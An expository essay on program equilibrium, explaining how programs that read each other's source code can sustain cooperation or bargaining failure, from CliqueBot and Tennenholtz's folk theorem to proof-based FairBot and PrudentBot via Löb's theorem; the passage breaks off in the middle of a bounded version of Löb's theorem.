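# Program equilibrium and conflict: how agents that model each other's decision procedures bargain or fight

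## From choosing actions to choosing decision procedures

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this setting, each player submits a computer program to act on its behalf instead of choosing an action directly, and every program can read the others' source code before it acts. Players can then make their actions depend on how the others decide as well as on what they do. This makes possible agreements that ordinary game theory rules out for self-interested players, but it also makes threats possible. Whether agents that understand each other this well will settle a dispute or fight over it depends on details that require a few definitions to state.

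### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The number measures how much the player wants that outcome, all things considered, so it already includes any concern the player has for others' welfare. The players act at the same time, and only once. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its actions. Players evaluate mixed strategies by their expected payoff.

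The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, tells it as a story about two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space for public use. To open it is to cooperate; to refuse is to defect. Each programmer would like best to refuse while the other opens, and would like least to open while the other refuses, but both prefer that both open to that both refuse. With the payoffs that Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, uses, the game looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

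| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response both to cooperation (a payoff of 3 instead of 2) and to defection (1 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

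A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome in the table, yet players end up there when each responds as well as possible to the other.

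One more quantity matters, because it measures how much harm the others can do. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game,

v₁ = min over s₂ of ( max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂) ),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff, s₂ ranges over the opponent's mixed strategies and a₁ over player 1's own actions. The opponent settles on the most damaging strategy, and player 1 then answers it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the most damaging strategy is to defect, the best answer is to defect as well, and the minimax payoff is therefore 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation passes this test and so does mutual defection. The outcome in which one side cooperates and the other defects fails it, since the cooperator gets 0 and could have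 had 1.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is about the temptation to defect, so disputes over how to divide something need a different example. A simple version of a game that John Nash studied in the 1950s has two players divide ten dollars. Each player simultaneously demands a whole number of dollars from zero to ten. If the demands add up to ten or less, each player receives what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

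In this demand game, any pair of demands that adds up to exactly ten is an equilibrium, because asking for more wrecks the deal and asking for less gives money away. There are eleven such pairs, all efficient, and the two players rank them in opposite orders. In a twelfth equilibrium, both players demand ten and get nothing. Neither can do better alone, because a demand for ten leaves nothing for the other player. For the same reason, each player's minimax payoff is zero, and every division is individually rational, including ten to nothing. Once the players expect a particular split, neither has a reason to deviate from it. But if each expects the other to give way, both may demand six and get nothing, when each could have had five. This is conflict in its simplest form, an outcome worse for both players than some agreement available to them.

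### When the other side can see how one decides

The definition of a best response holds the other player's action fixed. This is sensible when the other player knows nothing about how one decides, because its action can't depend on that. But if the other player follows a procedure that takes a description of one's own procedure as input, a change in how one decides can change what the other player does.

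The philosopher David Gauthier built an argument about morality on this possibility, and Wärneryd restates it as a small game. Players of the Prisoner's Dilemma choose between two dispositions, which are visible to everyone. A straightforward maximiser always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everybody else. Two constrained maximisers get 2 each, and in every other pairing both players defect and get 1 each. Nobody can get 3 by exploiting a cooperator. If one of two constrained maximisers switches to straightforward maximising, the other sees the switch and defects too, so the switcher's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Mutual constrained maximising is therefore a Nash equilibrium of this new game, and it produces cooperation. The original payoff table is unchanged, and defecting still yields one more for any given action of the other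 player. But each player now holds the other's procedure fixed when it considers its options, instead of the other's action.

In the demand game, the same power can leave both players with nothing. One player's procedure might demand seven dollars if the other's procedure is simply "demand three", and ten dollars otherwise. The other player's best response is "demand three", which earns three dollars, while any other procedure earns nothing. Seven dollars is also the most the first player can get against "demand three", so neither gains by changing procedures, and the seven-three split is an equilibrium. But nothing determines which player gets to use the aggressive procedure. If both use it, neither finds "demand three" on the other side, so both demand ten dollars and get nothing.

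Wärneryd objects on logical grounds that Gauthier's game leaves out other possible dispositions. A player could also cooperate with everyone, or cooperate with straightforward maximisers and defect against constrained ones. Once these two are added, Gauthier's original pair is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how to respond to the new ones. Completing the pair creates still more dispositions. This never ends, because with n dispositions and two actions there are 2ⁿ distinct ways of responding to them, and 2ⁿ is always larger than n.

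The problem remains for infinite sets, as Wärneryd shows with a version of Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose some set S contained every function from S to the available actions. We could then construct a function that, against each member s of S, takes a different action from the one s takes against itself. This function differs from every s in its response to s, so it cannot be in S, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no game with more than one available action can let players both observe each other's strategies perfectly and choose any possible response to them.

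Either the range of permitted responses or the precision of the observation has to be limited. Wärneryd prefers to limit the observation, so that each player learns only which broad class the other's strategy belongs to. Using computer programs as strategies restricts the responses instead. A program is a finite text in an agreed language, so players cannot use a way of responding that no permitted text expresses.

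### The program game

Take any two-player game and call it the base game, with action sets A₁ and A₂ and payoff functions u₁ and u₂. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of programs that the players may submit. A program p₁ takes the text of the other player's program p₂ as its input and outputs an action in A₁; write p₁(p₂) for that output. In the program game the players choose p₁ and p₂ simultaneously, and player i receives

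Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) ).

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can raise its payoff U by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz defines program equilibrium for any number of players and lets programs output mixed strategies as well as single actions.

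Player 1's program appears twice in the formula, once to determine player 1's own action and once as the input to player 2's program. Only the second use is new. If p₂ ignores its input and always plays the same action, the second use has no effect, and player 1 is back to best-responding against a fixed action. So program games add equilibria without removing the old ones. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the two programs that unconditionally play those actions form a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are therefore still an equilibrium of the program game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though reading each other's code makes cooperation possible.

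The formula presupposes that p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁) exist, and they may not. If each program begins by running the other to find out what it will do, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever outputs an action. A definition of the program game must therefore include some rule about halting, and authors have chosen different ones:

- Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program trivially halts. The price is a narrow set of programs, built on assignments, if-then-else statements and comparisons.
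- Duclaux and colleagues put the requirement on the set as a whole. It must be "mutually halting", meaning that every program in it terminates with an action when it receives any other program in it as input.
- Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also allows a default: if a program runs forever, the game treats it as having played some preset action, such as defection.
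- Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that randomise, and ask only that they halt against each other with probability 1. Where programs fail to do so, the payoffs are undefined.

Under Oesterheld's default, a program that never halts is treated as defecting. In the framework of Cooper and colleagues, a player might escape an unwelcome outcome by submitting a program that deliberately never halts, so the framework has to restrict which programs are permitted. In the demand game, if the default were "demand ten", any program that loops forever would act as a threat.

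The idea is much older than these refinements. Wärneryd traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, and to the "metagames" that Nigel Howard developed from their work, in which a player's action may depend on the opponent's strategy. Preston McAfee applied it to computable players in an unpublished 1984 paper, and J. V. Howard did so in print in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Ariel Rubinstein covered it in section 10.4 of a 1998 book on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz named the concept and based his construction on von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that all four works describe the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against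 everything else, and later authors call it CliqueBot. Oesterheld credits McAfee and J. V. Howard with first demonstrating cooperation, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with the folk theorems, which characterize the payoffs that program equilibria can reach. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit only J. V. Howard with introducing the concept, perhaps because McAfee's paper circulated only as a manuscript.

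### Delegates and predicted agents

These early authors had different situations in mind. Tennenholtz writes about internet auctions and software that bids for its owner. Howard's reference list includes work on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor has already acted on its forecast of a person's choice. The formula for Uᵢ fits both cases but rests on different assumptions in each.

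On the delegation reading, the players are principals, meaning the people, firms or states that write a program, hand it over and bear the consequences. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes program games from the standpoint of "actual or hypothetical" principals who design policies. The reading covers more than software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats program equilibrium as a sophisticated form of conditional delegation and compares it with legal contracts, in which each party's commitment to perform depends on the other's. It also compares it with shops' promises to match any competitor's price, which can make the monopoly price the dominant choice for every seller. Duclaux and colleagues extend the word "program" to include model weights, company bylaws and constitutions.

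Delegation depends on strong assumptions about what the programs can observe. Each program must receive the complete text of the other, exactly as it runs. The principals do not need to see anything, because they submit their programs simultaneously.

The construction relies just as much on the programs' outputs being binding, so that when a program outputs "cooperate", cooperation follows. Tennenholtz says that the computer running the programs doesn't need any authority to carry out the strategies they select. He assumes, as game theorists usually do, that someone carries them out. Without that assumption the construction fails, because a programmer who learns that both programs have output "cooperate" faces the original game again, where overriding the program yields 3 instead of 2.

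On the prediction reading, the agent is the procedure itself, with no separate player who chose it. Others can foresee what it will do because they have read its code, run a copy of it or simply know it very well. Observation therefore depends on the agent's way of deciding being visible to others, not on a disclosure rule. Binding the agent doesn't require a contract either, because the agent cannot depart from its procedure at the last moment. Any departure would itself be something the procedure does, and a good enough predictor would have foreseen it.

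On this reading, no one compares programs and submits one. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether an agent that is already deliberating should count the influence of its deliberation on what others have predicted. It is also less clear what the agent should hold fixed. When program equilibrium tests whether player 1 would gain by submitting a different program, it lets player 2's action change but holds player 2's program fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) argues that this falls short of full transparency. In the equilibrium concept it defends, the players know each other's strategies in every possible world, including the worlds in which one of them had chosen differently, so it may not be possible to hold the opponent's program fixed. According to the paper, how to adapt program equilibrium to that assumption is still an open question.

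A more practical doubt about predicted agents is whether others can really observe an agent's procedure. The economist Robert Frank has argued that evolution gave people involuntary signs of their dispositions, and facial expressions are hard to fake. Wärneryd replies that if every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors who grew green beards would do better still, and the beard would no longer identify cooperators. Players who reported their own strategies would have the same reason to lie. I see no answer to this objection when signs are easy to fake, and it weakens any account in which cooperation depends on looking cooperative. It is much weaker when the procedure is a text and the other side can check that this text is what runs. But then predicted agents, like delegates, depend on nobody being able to show one program and run another.

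## Programs that compare source code, and the folk theorem

CliqueBot brings about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without analysing its opponent at all. It only compares two texts:

> If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the two files, finds no difference and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other text while player 2 keeps CliqueBot, the comparison fails and player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Both are less than 2, so player 1 does best to stay with CliqueBot, and the same holds for player 2. A player facing CliqueBot cannot get 3, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies, which also cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014)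 named CliqueBot and called such a program unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

To make the comparison, the program needs its own text. Tennenholtz's language supplies it through a keyword that refers to the file in which the keyword appears. Without such a keyword, the program can be written as a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code. A quine can't store a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, it stores a template with a gap and fills the gap with a quotation of the template, which produces the text of the whole program. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that every general-purpose programming language allows this. It therefore makes little difference whether the rules of a program game give each program its own code or require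 the program to reconstruct it.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

CliqueBot plays an agreed action if the other program's source code matches its own, and a punishment if it doesn't. Replacing these with other agreements and punishments gives Tennenholtz's theorem.

Take a finite game with n players. Call a list of payoffs (x₁, …, xₙ) feasible if there are mixed strategies (s₁, …, sₙ) that give each player i an expected payoff of xᵢ when the players randomise independently. Let vᵢ be player i's minimax payoff. The theorem states that (x₁, …, xₙ) is the payoff of some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and

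xᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every player i.

Economists call results of this form folk theorems, after a result about repeated games that circulated among them before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defector in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but a program can punish a defector in that same round because it reads the defector's source code before it acts.

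To prove that every such payoff is attainable, Tennenholtz writes one program for all the players to submit. It contains the agreed strategies s₁ to sₙ and, for each player i, a set of strategies with which the others can hold player i to vᵢ. The program goes through the other players in order and compares each one's text with its own. If player i's text is the first that differs, the program plays its own player's part in punishing i. If every text matches, it plays its own player's part of the agreement. Players with different available actions can still submit the same program, because it looks up the instructions for whichever player it is acting for.

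If everyone submits this program, all the texts match and each player i gets xᵢ. If player i alone submits something else, the others' programs detect the mismatch and carry out the punishment, so player i gets at most vᵢ. Since vᵢ is no more than xᵢ, player i gains nothing by deviating.

The "only if" half needs a further step, which Tennenholtz leaves to the reader. Suppose a program equilibrium gave player i less than vᵢ. Programs in his language can test whether two texts are equal, but they cannot examine what a text does. So if player i submits a text unlike all the others, the other programs respond with some fixed combination of strategies, whatever instructions the new text contains. Player i can choose a text that plays the best response to that combination. By the definition of the minimax payoff, this earns at least vᵢ, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.

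The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement might be that player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects half the time. Player 1 then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 and player 2 expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Player 1 gets no more than it would from mutual defection, and player 2 gets the whole gain from cooperating. Player 1 still can't do better by submitting another program, since every deviation also yields at most 1.

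### What the theorem assumes

The program in the proof never runs another program, so it halts no matter which program it faces. Tennenholtz's language bans loops so that deviators' programs halt too. He assigns a very low payoff to any player who submits a faulty program and very high payoffs to everyone else.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows arbitrary programs and instead reduces a player's payoff the longer its program runs. If the program takes t steps, the payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never produces an action gets zero. This extends the method to some games that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. In one of them, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins $100, or they split it evenly if they tie. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because any number can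 be beaten by a larger one. In Fortnow's program game, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the two programs' texts match, and otherwise runs the other program and names one more than its output. A player who deviates either loses or has a program that runs forever, and gets zero either way.

Lowering payoffs as programs take longer to run also removes some equilibria. Fortnow gives a game in which player 1 can never get a payoff above 1 and can secure 1 by playing a certain action immediately. Player 1 therefore won't take even a few steps to read the opponent's code, so agreements that require it to do so fail.

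In Tennenholtz's theorem, each player picks one program without randomising over programs, the program outputs a mixed strategy, and the random draw happens after the programs have read each other. A deviator can therefore learn from the code the probability that a punisher will choose each action, but not which action it will choose. Some punishments depend on the action being unpredictable. In a game where one player wins by guessing the other's move, for example, a punisher whose code specified a single move would be easy to beat. Tennenholtz also mentions that a computer with k binary digits can represent probabilities only to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, but leaves this complication aside.

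A more serious limitation is that the draws are independent. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two players each fight or relinquish:

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax payoff is 2. The players would like to toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, which would give each an expected payoff of 5. But if they randomize independently, sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at p = 5/8. No program equilibrium covered by Tennenholtz's theorem gives the players equal payoffs above 3⅛.

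### Conditional commitments in general

Kalai and colleagues remove this limit without assuming that the players use software. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, which could be an agent, an advertisement or a contract. The model describes a device only by the action it selects against each device the other player might have chosen. A conditional commitment is a binding rule of this type.

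A device responds to the other device rather than to the action the other device selects, which avoids contradictions. Suppose two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, they cannot both keep their commitments. But if each advertisement must name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might print, then any two advertisements determine two prices.

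Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire one, and the lawyers then cooperate. The flexible lawyer works like CliqueBot, but checks whether the other lawyer is the same type rather than whether the other program has identical text.

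The spouses may also do without a lawyer, and the model requires this option. A set of devices is called voluntary if each player can play any action of the base game unconditionally and in private, meaning that the other side's device cannot respond differently depending on which unconditional action the player chose. This rules out the aggressive procedure for the ten-dollar game that demands seven dollars if the other player unconditionally demands three, and ten dollars otherwise.

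The commitment folk theorem states that every finite two-player game has a voluntary set of devices whose equilibria yield every individually rational payoff that the players could reach with correlated strategies. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, such as a coin toss that decides which player fights. The players can use the same set of devices for every agreement.

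The proof needs a coin toss that neither player can bias and that requires no outsider. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a custody dispute. Each parent submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2, along with a contract under which one parent gets custody if the numbers match and the other gets it if they don't. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gives each of them an equal chance of custody, whatever number the other picks.

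The general construction works in the same way. Each device consists of a proposed correlated strategy, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two proposals match, the devices add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to look up the outcome. In the fighting game, a fractional part below ½ might mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and any other value the reverse. With r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the fractional part is 0.3, and player 1 fights. If player 2 draws r₂ uniformly, the fractional part is also uniform, whatever r₁ player 1 chooses. If the proposals differ, both devices play their fallback actions, which the players have drawn in advance from their minimax strategies, so a player who refuses the agreement earns no more than the minimax payoff.

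In this construction the players randomise when they choose their devices, so the results of their draws are part of the devices. A device that could read and respond to the other side's r or fallback action would break the construction, so Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices. Programs that read everything can get the same result by punishing. In Fortnow's version, each player writes a random string into an otherwise fixed program, the two programs combine their strings, and any departure from the fixed part triggers the punishment. The 3⅛ in the fighting game therefore comes from requiring each player to choose a single program with certainty, and it disappears once players may randomise over programs.

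Reaching every payoff exactly usually requires an infinite set of devices, though a finite set is enough if the agreed probabilities are all multiples of some fraction 1/n. Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs, and that finding out which of them are natural in real life would take a different kind of study.

### Enforcing an agreement without choosing it

Both folk theorems are usually good news in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players could not enforce cooperation before. The ten-dollar game has no such enforcement problem. All eleven efficient splits were already Nash equilibria, so reading code adds no efficient split. All eleven remain equilibria when programs with fixed demands play the game.

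Letting players submit programs that compare source code does add wasteful equilibria. Suppose both players submit a program that demands one dollar if the texts match and ten dollars otherwise. Each player gets one dollar, and eight dollars go to waste. In the base game, either player could gain by demanding nine instead. In the program game, a player who changes the demand also changes the text, so the other program demands ten and the deviator gets nothing. One dollar each is therefore a program equilibrium. The same construction works for every pair of demands that adds up to ten or less, because each player's minimax payoff is zero and no feasible payoff is lower. There are 66 such whole-dollar pairs, and 55 of them waste part of the ten dollars.

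The option to opt out helps very little here, because it guarantees a player no more than its minimax payoff.

The theorems also give the players no way to settle on one of these equilibria. If one player submits the matching program for a five-five split and the other submits the matching program for six-four, both have offered reasonable agreements, but the programs' texts differ. Each program therefore punishes the other player by demanding ten dollars, and both players get nothing. With fixed demands of five and four, they would have received nine dollars between them. The harsh punishment that makes every agreement enforceable also increases the players' losses when they fail to choose the same equilibrium.

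Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of an estate agent's office that has a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. It is hard to imagine that they would without communicating. Kalai and colleagues expect non-binding talk beforehand to fix this, as it does in ordinary property sales. That seems right when both sides mainly want a deal, but it is less convincing when they rank the contracts in opposite orders, since each then has a reason to insist on its favourite. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that someone could design a smaller set of devices that supports only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. But the players would then have to agree on which set to use, and a player who expects to do well out of an unfair split has no reason to accept a set that allows only fair ones.

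### Brittleness

Programs that compare source code can fail to cooperate even when both players want the same outcome. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a tiny change to CliqueBot that doesn't affect how it runs, such as an added comment. The original and the altered version defect against each other, and both players get 1 instead of 2. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect on one another, although all the programs follow the same rule.

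With more than two players, a stray comment can make the programs punish different players. Suppose three players use Tennenholtz's program and player 3's copy contains an extra comment. The programs of players 1 and 2 match each other, so both punish player 3. Player 3's program compares itself with player 1's first, finds a difference and punishes player 1, who has done nothing wrong.

An obvious repair is to give the program a list of other texts with which it should also cooperate. But if someone adds the original CliqueBot to the list, the extended program cooperates with CliqueBot, while CliqueBot finds an unfamiliar text and defects, so the extended program gets 0 and CliqueBot gets 3. The list should therefore include only programs that cooperate with the program that contains it. Barasz and colleagues object that even a carefully written list leaves all the reasoning to the programmer,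 who has to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation. The extended program will still defect against a trustworthy program that nobody thought to list.

Comparing behaviour would be more sensible than comparing text, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Oesterheld examines four more flexible programs, which either try to prove something about how the opponent will act or run the opponent's code to find out. With suitable settings, all four cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot's reliance on comparing text leads to mutual defection with each of them.

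How much this brittleness matters depends on who the players are. Two firms that sign a contract work from a single document, and neither expects an altered copy to bind the other. Similarly, principals who can agree on a program's text in advance can mostly avoid the problem by checking the file before they submit it. Agents that different people wrote separately, or that only predict one another, have no common document. They may decide in the same way for the same reasons and still fail CliqueBot's test, so any cooperation between them has to depend on what their programs do.

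## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

To cooperate with a program whose text differs from its own, a program needs some way to find out what the other will do. One way is to search for a mathematical proof. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which follows this rule:

> If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with this program, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

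The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Axioms about numbers are enough because a fixed code, like the one the logician Kurt Gödel devised, turns every program and proof into a number. FairBot gets its own text the same way CliqueBot does.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because there is a short proof that it does. DefectBot always defects, so if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and then the opponent does.

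Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome without hints, himself included, at first wrongly expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

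### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem states:

If ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA proves that φ is true if provable, then PA proves φ itself.

Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Anyone who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. So for any statement φ, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ.

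For most statements, this makes □φ → φ no easier to establish than φ. FairBots are different, because their code guarantees the conditional. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof then runs as follows:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof, so ⊢ □A → B. In the same way, ⊢ □B → A.
2. Together these give ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
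3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each program's search succeeds and both do cooperate. The argument works even if the two programs' texts differ.

### What happens to the infinite regress

FairBot 1 still seems to have to prove that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves something, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of the question. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

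The mistake is to assume that a proof about a search must retrace the search. Löb's proof uses a sentence about its own provability instead. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate". A standard construction in logic produces a sentence Ψ for which

⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C).

Ψ therefore amounts to "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate". The rest takes four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so PA can also prove that Ψ has one. From Ψ and □Ψ together, C follows, so C has a proof too. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives ⊢ □Ψ → □C.
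2. The programs' code gives ⊢ □C → C, as shown above.
3. Hence ⊢ □Ψ → C. This is what Ψ amounts to, so ⊢ Ψ.
4. Now that Ψ has a proof, ⊢ □Ψ, and step 3 gives ⊢ C.

Only step 2 depends on what the programs do, and the argument contains no endless chain of "proves that the other proves". Critch and colleagues conjecture that there is a more direct argument in which an entire proof refers to itself.

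By Löb's theorem, PA proves that two FairBots cooperate with each other, so both cooperate. Mutual defection may also look consistent with their code, since both would defect if they found no proof, but the theorem establishes that a proof exists. The result is cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it has no corresponding rule for proofs of defection.

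Two FairBots still cooperate when their programs differ in ways that stop CliqueBots from cooperating, such as an added comment or a different programming language. They can even use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues consider one FairBot that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and another that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but the FairBots still cooperate because the proof of their cooperation uses only facts that PA can prove.

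False axioms can leave FairBots able to cooperate with each other but unprotected against other programs. Suppose an opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent can prove that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and is exploited.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main defect, and they design PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

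- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot meets it, and PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate by the same circular argument as two FairBots. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself and is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

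The second condition uses the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists would also prove PA consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove every statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

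Barasz and colleagues argue that decency does not require a program to repay CooperateBot's cooperation. They compare the situation to that of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated into something worse and did not, so it has technically "cooperated", yet nobody feels obliged to repay it. If the person did care about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

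Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs a test against a third party, like PrudentBot's, to defect against CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot. A modal agent's actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent acts towards the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

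No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, some opponent cooperates with every program except that one. The problem remains among modal agents, because if two of them ever behave differently towards a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot, which protects itself by defecting against DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with sufficiently slow-moving variants of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough against opponents that arise naturally, and they doubt that TrollBot would arise naturally, but they have no formal version of this claim.

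These programs can also fail to reach a bargain, a limit that matters more for conflict. In the ten-dollar game, suppose one program demands six dollars if it finds a proof that the other demands four, and the other demands four if it finds a proof that the first demands six. Each demands ten if it finds no such proof. Löb's theorem implies that they split the money six-four. But if both players submit the first program, neither copy ever demands four, so there is no proof that either does. Both demand ten and get nothing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without solving them.

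### Searches with a length limit

FairBot as defined so far is not strictly a program because, as Oesterheld notes, no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Critch therefore limits the search. His version, which later papers call DupocBot(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every text of up to k characters. DupocBot(k) cooperates if one of these texts proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

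Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this program, since a proof of cooperation might exist and be longer than k characters. Critch proves a version that does. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose f is a computable function that grows fast enough, and for some k₁,

⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that

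⊢ for all k > k₂, p[k].

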